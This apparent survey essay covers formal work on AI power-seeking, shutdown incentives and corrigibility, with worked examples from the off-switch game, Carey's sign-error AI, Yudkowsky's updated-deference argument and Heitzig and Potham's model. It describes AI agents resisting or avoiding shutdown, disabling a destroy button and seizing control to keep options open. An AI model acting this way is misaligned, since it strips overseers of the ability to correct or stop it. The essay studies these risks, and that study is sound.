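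The theorem's usefulness for predicting behaviour therefore depends on what an AI could realistically achieve. If it had a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most goals would give it some reason to try, unless it was already doing well or would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. In a world with many strong rivals, trying could be dangerous and could close off other things the AI wanted, such as a quiet, private life, to use Tarsney's example.

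### Agents with random desires

Tarsney's argument about survival assumes that the agent cares only about the final outcome. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also allows an agent to care about how it gets there. A planner might want a park, but not one won by a publicity campaign. For that planner, a park won by campaigning and a park obtained without it are different outcomes, so a position that requires campaigning no longer offers every outcome available without it.

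Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we sample at random. Each possible world gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. These numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. Knowing that one would give her more money or better technology doesn't help us predict which she will choose.

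Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is as good or bad for Sia as that result, but the expected value of an act with many possible results is an average of their values, which tends to be middling. When she has at least three acts to choose from, a middling one is less likely to be the best. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example, which assumes normally distributed desires, Sia's chances of choosing the three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

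This bias doesn't clearly favour power. If Sia improved her own intelligence, for example, she might be unable to foresee her later choices, so the improvement could leave more to chance.

Sia is also biased towards options that leave her more choices later. Suppose she sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and her desires for them are independent, the first is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. For the same reason, she is biased towards preserving her desires. Suppose she can keep her desires and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. If she cares whether her desires change, there are three possible worlds, and she keeps her desires in two of them, so she has a 2/3 chance of keeping them.

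Like the robot that knows its rewards, Sia can wait without valuing flexibility. But suppose she won't learn what she wants until tomorrow, when she can choose from the nine remaining prizes. If their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, waiting is worth 0.9 on average and taking today's prize is worth 0.5, so she would always wait and would give up as much as 0.4 to do so. If she instead has several desires with fixed weights, their weighted sum works like a single desire.

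A bias towards having more choices later can also conflict with power in the ordinary sense. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of her possible plans start with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is likely to risk her life for choices she might never get to make. The bias needn't favour eliminating humanity either, because other agents create situations that call for decisions, and a future without people might give Sia fewer choices.

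### What is worth having and what is worth pursuing

Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't try to become one. Gallow uses this example to separate two claims that people often conflate when discussing instrumental convergence: that power would be useful to an agent that had it, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue power. The second claim also depends on the effort and resources required, the chance of success, the consequences of failure, and what else the agent could do with its time.

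The same distinction applies to menus. For Kreps's diner, having chicken on the steakhouse's menu is worth 0.1. Suppose she could ask the owner to add it, with an even chance of success, but the effort and embarrassment of asking would lower her utility by 0.06. The expected benefit of asking is 0.05, so she shouldn't ask, even though she values the option.

One reply is that acquiring power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about the agent's desires. This is right about some drawbacks, such as having to deceive people, which only some agents would mind. But others, such as the time it takes, depend on ability. An agent that can earn a fortune in a minute rather than over a career has more time left for whatever else it wants to do. So greater ability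 can make power more attractive to many agents, though we can't conclude that the drawbacks would be small for all of them.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the 2026 paper by Thorstad, divides the argument further:

- Goal realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
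- Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would do so to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The usual argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI depends on the last of these claims. Thorstad points out that many people who want money will work for it, far fewer will rob a bank for it, and hardly any seek permanent control over humanity. Tarsney's propositions mainly support the first claim, and also the second when the sacrifice is small enough. They don't establish how much harm an agent would accept.

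Thorstad also tests the implications of the shutdown theorems by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep in different ways. Dreamland replaces the single off state, and an agent that enters it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions, so developers could make an AI harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a sensible agent would treat all the ways of counting sheep alike, then the number of states isn't a good guide to behaviour in the original problem either.

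Kreps's formula avoids this difficulty for an agent with uncertain values. A second way of counting sheep adds value only if the agent might come to prefer it to everything else available. If the agent would be indifferent between all the ways of counting sheep, whatever its tastes turned out to be, having many of them is worth no more than having one.

### Agents with several goals

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that something that serves one of an agent's goals might not serve its whole set of goals. Money would serve many of his own goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know its goals and how much weight each one has.

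Let wᵢ be the weight of goal i and gᵢ the expected change in how well the agent achieves it if it pursues power, including the effects of failing. The agent should then pursue power only if

Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ > 0.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives an example of how much an agent's other goals can matter. An agent cares about spending the next week with its family and about making one paperclip. Taking over the world would let it check and recheck the paperclip, but would ruin the week by requiring a month away from its family. If staying home leaves a 1 percent chance that the paperclip doesn't exist, and taking over would remove that doubt, the agent should take over only if it gives the week with its family less than about 1 percent of the total weight.

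This protection disappears if the agent is so capable that it can take over without leaving home. Extra goals can also make power more attractive if power serves them too. An AI that wanted to run a hospital and a shipping company might have more use for money than one that wanted only to run the hospital. Having several values restrains an agent from seeking power when doing so would damage something it cares about enough, and we can't determine whether it would from the number of values.

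Uncertainty can restrain an agent in a similar way. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 0.2 chance that people's control over their own future matters. Permanently taking that control away would be worth −1 to the AI if it matters and 0.3 if it doesn't. Acting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.04, so the AI would act if it had to decide today. If it could learn the answer first, it would act only if the control didn't matter, for an expected value of 0.24. It should therefore wait unless the chance of still being able to act later is below 1/6. Waiting has value because permanent takeover removes the option of leaving people in charge, which the AI may later want. The AI would have much less reason to wait if it could take control now and return it later without harm.

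Tarsney had already considered agents that dislike power-seeking in itself. He accepts that if this dislike could be arbitrarily strong, no instrumental goal would be certain to attract every agent. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to like power-seeking in itself as to dislike it, so the usefulness of power could still make power-seeking more likely than not. He leaves a full treatment to later work.

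We can see how much this reply achieves by returning to the planner, which valued the publicity budget at 0.125. Suppose the appeal of campaigning itself is a random number, uniform between −1 and 1. The planner seeks the budget if the two values add up to more than zero, which has a probability of about 0.56. The budget's usefulness raises the probability only slightly above one half, so it doesn't help much in predicting behaviour. Tarsney notes, though, that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

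Thorstad's argument is hard to reconcile with the assumption of ignorance. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap the two numbers on paper doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Similarly, training doesn't select an AI's goals by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad thinks a system able to learn about morality from broad data would be unlikely to end up with dramatically harmful goals. As part of his case, he reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research.

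A model's answer to a question is weak evidence about how it would act with real power, so this doesn't establish that trained systems will have a strong aversion to taking control. But Thorstad is right that counting possible goals can't establish that they will lack one. Tarsney's reply works for an observer who knows nothing about an agent. Once we know something about its training, we have to ask whether that training made it more or less willing to harm people to achieve its goals.

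The objection about shuffled values is also weaker when the agent itself is uncertain about what its goals are or should be. Goals that an AI thinks it may turn out to have, or ought to have, can directly affect its choices, while goals it might have had under different training do not. If the AI expects to learn more before acting, it may keep resources available even for a goal it thinks is probably wrong.

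### When one agent's options cost another

More power for one agent doesn't have to mean less for another. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other order someone suggested. Each person could get any order for certain, so they all have absolute power at once. If two of them wanted different toppings and neither would give way, each could get their own choice only if the other couldn't prevent it. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, but leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

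*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) studies rivalry by calculating POWER for two simulated agents in a maze, one representing a human and the other a fast-learning AI. The maze has 31 cells and the agents can share a cell, so there are 31 × 31 = 961 joint positions. For each of many random reward functions, the human learns the best way to behave while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then fix the human's behaviour and train the AI to do as well as it can against that behaviour, using random reward functions that are independent of the human's.

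For each joint position, the experimenters calculated each agent's POWER, the future reward it could expect on average across these goals. They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER, which would be 1 if they always rose and fell in proportion and −1 if one always fell in proportion as the other rose.

| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
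| Can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four correlations were negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. When the agents could share a cell, the short-sighted human's POWER at one position was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where the AI had more places to go.

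These numbers depend heavily on how the experimenters assigned rewards. Each agent's reward depended on both agents' positions, so its reward for standing in a given cell changed at random whenever the other agent moved. If the human had cared only about its own position, and the agents could pass through each other, the AI's movements would not have affected the human's reward. The negative correlations in the top row therefore show that agents can become rivals when each has preferences about where the other is, but not that agents with unrelated private goals will compete.

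Banning the agents from sharing a cell introduced a more direct conflict. The correlation became less negative for short-sighted agents, because both did worse when they were adjacent and so shared an interest in staying apart, but far-sighted agents became more opposed. The AI had its highest POWER when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had much less POWER when it risked being trapped. Signs of this blocking strategy appeared fairly suddenly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

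In this maze, an AI that knew its rewards would block the corridor only if doing so helped it earn them. If it didn't yet know its rewards but would learn them on arrival, it would value positions by their POWER. That could give it a reason to move within reach of the corridor before it had any specific use for trapping the human. Uncertainty about its own rewards could therefore lead the AI to reduce the human's options.

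The human can't adapt to the trained AI, which probably exaggerates the conflict. Harris and simonsdsuo also describe their results as anecdotal and suggest testing other reward distributions. They found that the two agents' POWER became less opposed as their goals became more similar, and perfectly aligned when their goals were identical.

An agent can also reduce one party's options while trying to help another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander on a grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much the user's actions determine where the user ends up. The assistant's objective didn't include the bystander. They then compared the bystander's empowerment under this assistant with its empowerment under a reference assistant, such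 as one that acted at random.

Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, so a shortage of space doesn't fully explain the harm. The assistant's ability doesn't fully explain it either, because a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm.

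Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this harm must occur. Consider the moves that help the user and cost the bystander at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant makes such moves than the reference assistant, counting later moves for less. If the bystander gains at most ε from everything else the assistant does differently, it must lose overall whenever

ηδ > ε.

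For example, five extra moves that each cause the bystander a loss of at least 0.2 outweigh total gains of less than 1. The theorem mostly adds up gains and losses, but it shows what an observer should measure. It holds even if the assistant doesn't want power or know that the bystander exists. An assistant that is unsure what its user wants could block a bystander's path while trying to keep every path open for the user.

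## Whose options does an AI unsure of human values protect?

Suppose an AI assistant arranges dinner for Kreps's diner, who will crave steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. The assistant values the dinner at 1 if she gets the dish she craves and 0 otherwise, so ordering steak in advance is worth 0.9 on average. It could instead book a restaurant that serves both dishes and let her order. If she orders the wrong dish with probability e, perhaps because she is tired, letting her order is worth 1 − e on average, so the assistant should leave the choice to her when e is below 0.1.

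The assistant might also find out what she craves and order for her at the last minute. If it misjudges her craving with probability m, this plan is worth 1 − m. With e at 0.05 and m at 0.02, the three plans are worth 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, so the assistant should order for her. If she enjoys ordering for herself, and that enjoyment is worth more than 0.03 to her, the assistant should let her. But uncertainty about her craving is only a reason to keep both dishes available until either she or the assistant knows which one she wants.

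### The off-switch game

The best-known argument that uncertainty makes an AI defer to people comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, and it has three possible moves:

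- It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, which is worth U.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

A rational person stops the robot exactly when U is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is the value of flexibility for a menu with two items, acting and being off. By waiting, the robot learns from the person's decision before it acts, so Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the action is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the robot would give up as much as 0.2 to keep its off switch working.

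This depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch, waiting would never beat the better of the other two moves.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model someone who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. In the example, if β is 0.5, the person approves the good action 88 percent of the time and the bad one 2 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.79, so the robot still waits. If β is 1, the figures are 73 and 12 percent, waiting is worth only 0.63, and the robot acts without asking.

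When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how closely the person's decisions follow U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the mean is 1 and the person is perfectly rational, increasing σ from 1 to 2 raises Δ from 0.08 to 0.40.

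At the other extreme, a robot that is certain of U will defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so making it as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

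The robot must also be able to ask without penalty. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the main results need this assumption. If the diner errs 5 percent of the time and interrupting her subtracts 0.08, letting her order is worth 0.87, so the assistant should order the steak without asking.

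The most important assumption here is that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The assistant does this when it works out the diner's craving and orders for her. *The Veto Variable* describes a related 2017 result by Smitha Milli and coauthors. If a person isn't perfectly rational, a machine that infers and acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys their instructions.

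### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and his coauthors drop this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

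| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, users with version 1.0 should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to them on average, and users with version 2.0 should accept. The average payoff is then 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because users with version 1.0 no longer turn down code that would have worked. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational and shares its interests.

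If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and get an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything it knows. If the AI knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often, so informing users better does not reliably keep an AI deferential.

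### An error the AI can't detect

An AI can also be uncertain about the wrong things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers systems that learn a person's reward function, as the off-switch robot does, but may have a mistake in their code. In one example, an AI chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, in which case the AI calculates the value of the risky plan as 2 + 52θ.

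The faulty AI doesn't know θ, and it believes that the person does. But it calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54, so the risky plan beats the safe one either way. It can learn only about θ from the person's instructions, so it ignores them, including an instruction to shut down. It loses 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The remaining cases can't make up for this because no plan is actually worth more than 2.

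Carey then considers an AI that engineers have hard-coded to obey the shutdown instruction. The person can now order the safe plan and shut the AI down if it takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI may find a way to avoid the situation in which the instruction works. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward instead equals what the AI expects to receive by continuing, its behaviour depends on trivial details. It avoids the shutdown button if doing so has a slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware, but leaves the button alone if avoiding it has a slight drawback.

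The sign error is artificial, but Carey's broader point is hard to dispute. People need a shutdown button most when the rest of the design has failed, so the button shouldn't depend on the AI having the right prior and reward function. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers could verify on its own, along with some incentive for the AI to keep it.

### What happens when the AI has finished learning?

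Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that even a correctly programmed AI would stop deferring to people. *updated deference* sets out the argument with an AI that thinks one of three goals is the true one and that people know which. Suppose the three are equally likely and no outcome serves more than one. If the AI has to guess, its expected score is 1/3. If people would score 0.6 on the right goal without it, it should let them switch it off.

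But the AI may do better by avoiding shutdown, watching people until it knows the goal, and then pursuing that goal itself. If it can foresee achieving 0.95 this way, it should resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Designers might try to prevent it from learning the goal by making people's behaviour uninformative, but this would also remove its reason to leave matters to people, which was its belief that their behaviour would follow the right goal.

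If the right goal is among the three, people get 0.95 instead of 0.6 but lose control. If all three are wrong, the result is much worse. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips but doesn't know their favourite colour. It has no further use for people once they tell it the colour.

The same article reports replies from Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the off-switch paper who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell argues that the paperclip AI's prior rules out everything people actually want, and that designers should never give an AI such a prior. If the prior left out the exact truth but included something 0.1 percent different, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve on their own. He also points out that continuing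 to run and observe is itself an action, so unless that action is certain to be harmless, the AI should propose it and wait for an answer.

Yudkowsky responds that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule we currently know how to write to leave the AI far from human values at that point. He thinks even a perfect rule would produce an AI that did the right thing rather than one that let people correct it.

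Russell's figure of 99.9 percent depends on what "0.1 percent different" means. Suppose the AI's utility function differs from the true one by at most ε on every possible outcome. Then the outcome it chooses can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, since it can overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best outcome by ε. If the functions agree closely only on familiar outcomes, there is no such limit. People's ordinary choices reveal little about unfamiliar outcomes, and a very capable AI could cause many of them. Russell's point about waiting also helps only if the AI thinks people might know better, which the paperclip AI doesn't.

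Yudkowsky's argument is weaker when the AI can keep learning only if people keep choosing. If the diner's cravings change every night and become clear only when she orders, the assistant can't learn them once and then take over. An AI may also never be able to infer some things. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have a machine-learning model infer someone's taste in risotto by comparing recipes with different amounts of butter. From these comparisons, the model can learn only how the person ranks the recipes, not how much better one is than another. In their game, too, the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. But if it expects that neither it nor people can ever resolve some of that uncertainty, it will average over the possibilities and act.

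### Deference without uncertainty

Some designs try to make an AI accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty about its goal. *The Veto Variable* describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences that is neutral between shorter and longer runs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a robot that can block or cause its own shutdown, and requires the robot's preferences over outcomes and its preferences over shutdown to be independent of each other.

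*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward can satisfy all five conditions for corrigibility that Nate Soares and coauthors proposed in 2015. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper instead proposes several rewards in a strict order, so that the AI considers its task only after meeting the safety requirements. This is like Nora's rule of putting health first and using enjoyment only to break ties. The fixed order of the AI's values restrains it, and would restrain it just as much if it had no doubts about any of them.

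### Rewarding an AI for preserving options

Designers can also reward an AI directly for keeping options open. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because we may later want the AI to do something else in the same place. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, it can no longer put flowers in the vase. They therefore add a bonus for the tasks the AI could still complete, which is proportional to

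Σᵢ F(i) E[γ^N(i)].

F(i) is the probability of future task i, N(i) is the number of steps the AI would need to complete it, and γ is the discount rate. If γ is 0.9, a task that takes two steps counts for 0.81, and an impossible task counts for 0. This is another version of Kreps's formula, with future tasks in place of future tastes.

The future-tasks bonus distinguishes better between small and large irreversible effects than a reward for being able to return to the starting state. An AI making an omelette has to break some eggs, so it can't return to the starting state whatever else it does. A reward for reversibility then gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire as well. With the future-tasks bonus, it would lose much more reward by burning down the kitchen than by breaking the eggs.

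However, these are tasks for the AI to complete. If a person is about to eat some sushi, doing so will make every future task that involves the sushi impossible, so the AI has an incentive to take it away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the AI with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. If the two would need n and n′ steps to complete a task, the task counts for the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. By default the person eats the sushi, so tasks that need it count for 0 whether or not the AI takes it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this comparison removes the incentive to interfere when the environment has no randomness. In small simulated worlds, the AI interfered only when the comparison was left out.

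Attainable utility preservation, a similar method that Turner and two coauthors proposed in 2020, penalises an AI for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the AI from accumulating power. The method makes the comparison afresh at each step. Krakovna and her coauthors criticise this with the example of a robot that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door. It would have a reason if the comparison were with never having left the house.

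Both methods measure the AI's abilities, not people's. An AI that locked someone out of their house and kept the key could still complete nearly every task involving the house, so it would lose little of its bonus. The default policy doesn't solve this, because it only removes tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

### Counting people's options

To protect people's options directly, an AI needs a way to measure those options. The usual measure is empowerment, which Yang and colleagues trained their assistant to increase. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment isn't clearly linked to achieving goals and overlooks people's mistakes. They instead measure each person's power in bits, based on the squared chances of attaining each possible goal.

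Their AI doesn't try to learn what anyone wants, partly because people's goals change and are hard to identify. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence for this concern. For example, people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, and recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend. An assistant that tried to satisfy the diner's cravings might do so by getting her used to steak. But an AI that ignores her goals would be indifferent between a steak-only restaurant and a chicken-only one, because both give her 0 bits, even though she is nine times as likely to want steak.

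To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σₕ 2^(−ξI(h)),

where ξ is a positive number that controls how strongly the AI avoids inequality. Suppose ξ is 1. Two people with 1 bit each give a total of 0. If one has 0 bits and the other has 2, the total is about −0.32. However much power the second person gains, the total stays below 0 while the first has none.

More generally, no gains to k others who also started with 1 bit can justify taking one person from 1 bit to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ at 3, this protects a person's last bit against gains to up to seven others. With more people, the protection can fail. If ξ is 1, for example, raising two others above 2 bits each justifies taking the first person's last bit. Protecting one person against gains to 8 billion others would require ξ to be about 33.

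Heitzig and Potham then combine these totals over time and across possible futures, adding parameters that penalise periods of low power and unpredictable results. Their AI chooses actions with higher scores more often, but doesn't always choose the highest. The score probably leaves out some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it might sacrifice those.

An AI with this objective would not offer people as many options as possible. Suppose someone picks from a menu of k options, each of which achieves a different goal, and finds the one they want with probability

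e^β/(e^β + k − 1).

Here a larger β means a more reliable person (the opposite of its role in the off-switch game). The sum that determines their power is k times this probability raised to the power ζ, where ζ is 2 if we square the chances as before. Adding an option increases k but makes every option harder to find. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best menu size,

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

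For someone with a β of 2, this is about 6.

| Options | Chance of finding the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

The limit on menu size comes from squaring the probabilities as well as from human error. If ζ were 1, the sum would keep rising towards e^β as the menu grew, and no menu would be too long. The model also assumes that a person who makes a mistake is equally likely to pick any other option. If the person could search the menu or ignore most of it, the best size could be much larger. Somebody also has to decide which six options to offer. The formula treats all goals alike, so it doesn't prevent the AI from leaving out the one the person wants.

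In another example, a person giving orders errs 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 percent. Obeying at once gives the person a score of 0.89 for getting what they want, and asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96. Asking twice lowers the score slightly, so the AI asks once.

The result on shutdown is less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham let the AI decide whether its pause and destroy buttons work. Over most of the range they examine, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently deprive people of the power its help gives them. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use it too often. When a person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without, the AI keeps the pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. So the more useful the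 AI is, the more reason it has to resist being paused. This AI forms no beliefs about what people want, so unlike the off-switch robot, it can't treat a press of the button as evidence that it is doing harm.

These results come from small models, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. They expect such an AI might gain more power for itself than for people, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped people achieve their goals.

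### Would an uncertain AI protect people for its own sake?

Every design so far gives the AI an objective that refers to people or to the tasks they may set. A more hopeful view is that an AI wouldn't need such an objective. If it couldn't predict what it would later value, it would avoid closing off possible futures. People are a source of ideas, cultures and discoveries that it couldn't produce alone, and it couldn't know which of these it would eventually need. Destroying or controlling people would therefore be a mistake by the AI's own standards, whatever it turned out to want.

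This is a good reason for an uncertain AI not to exterminate people, since it couldn't reverse that. It is a much weaker reason to leave them in control if the AI might be able to give control back later. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that people should run the world and that it should. The right arrangement is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0, and it will learn which is right before anything important happens. If it leaves people in charge for now, there is a probability b that it can still take over later. If it takes over now, there is a probability r that it can later return control undamaged. The two plans are worth

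(1 + b)/2 and (1 + r)/2.

The AI should leave people in charge only if b is greater than r. Its uncertainty about human values makes both plans better than a permanent decision, but doesn't favour either. An AI that expected people to switch it off or build a rival would have a low b, and might take control to keep its options open.

The value of new ideas doesn't fill this gap. An AI could preserve people as a source of ideas without giving them any say over its actions, much as we might protect a rainforest for undiscovered medicines. It might also get new ideas from other AI systems, which would make each additional source worth less to it. The same reasoning would also favour stopping people if they seemed likely to close off more futures than they opened.

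Now suppose the assistant and the diner have to share one dish, and the assistant cares only about its own craving. It will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, independently of what she wants. If it learns its craving and then orders, it gets 1. If she orders what she craves, their cravings match with probability 0.82, so leaving the choice to her is worth 0.82 to the assistant, less than the 0.9 it expects from ordering steak in advance. It values having both dishes on the menu only if it does the ordering. The off-switch robot defers because its designers made it try to satisfy the person's preferences.

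## What has been observed in people and in AI systems?

Kreps's diner pays for a second dish because she doesn't know what she will crave. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice: an Experimental Analysis* (Dean and McNeill, 2014) tested whether real people pay for options for this reason. Dean and McNeill hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to add pairs of three-digit numbers. A "Low" contract paid $0.20 for 20 correct sums, a "High" contract paid $0.40 for 50, and a "Flex" contract let the worker do either.

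After working once under each contract, the workers chose between pairs of contracts, with small side payments attached to one or the other. A computer then picked one of these choices at random to set the contract for a final session. The Flex contract combined the Low and High menus, so a worker who gave up at least a cent to have Flex instead of Low, and did the same when the alternative was High, showed a strict preference for flexibility.

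Dean and McNeill set aside 115 of the 239 workers because they seemed not to be paying attention. Some of these had turned down a side payment larger than any contract could pay. Among the remaining 124 workers, 35 percent had a strict preference for flexibility, and only 6 percent preferred a contract with fewer options. If they had picked at random from all the consistent patterns of answers, these figures would have been 17 and 42 percent.

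The workers also tended to use the options they paid for, as Ahn and Sarver's two conditions require. Among those who paid to add the 20-sum option to the High contract, 37 percent had done 20 sums when they worked under Flex, compared with 9 percent of the others. For the 50-sum option, the figures were 77 and 42 percent. But each worker had worked under Flex only once before choosing, so these comparisons between groups can't show that any one worker's taste for effort varied.

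In a second version with 149 other workers, the high-paying option required either 30 sums or 70, with equal probability. The workers found out which after picking a contract but before starting work. Of the 61 who passed the attention checks, 41 percent strictly preferred flexibility when the number was uncertain, compared with 23 percent when they knew it would be 30 and 16 percent when they knew it would be 70.

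This is good evidence that people pay more for options when they expect to learn something before choosing. However, the workers learned a fact about the job rather than about their own tastes. A worker who would always do 30 sums for $0.40, but never 70, has settled preferences and would still pay for the Flex contract here. Uncertain tastes are a better explanation for the first version, where the workers knew exactly what each contract required. Dean and McNeill considered whether those workers were afraid of running out of time, but the ones who had worked too slowly to finish 50 sums were, if anything, less likely to want flexibility (17 percent against 39 percent).

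### Paying to decide now or later

People seem more likely to choose commitment when they are deciding between sums of money that arrive at different times. Someone may plan to wait for a larger payment but then take a smaller one that comes sooner. If they gave in to temptation, they should have been willing to pay beforehand to commit, but if their circumstances changed, they should have been willing to pay for flexibility.

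In *Pre-Commitment and Flexibility in a Time Decision Experiment*, Casari (2006) tested demand for commitment and flexibility using real delays before payment. Some people paid to reduce their future choices, and others paid to expand them. Two thirds didn't fit the standard model, in which people discount the future at a constant rate. In the published version, Casari (2009) concludes that commitment was common enough to favour changing preferences over uncertainty as the explanation. But because some people wanted commitment and others wanted flexibility, neither explanation is likely to cover everyone.

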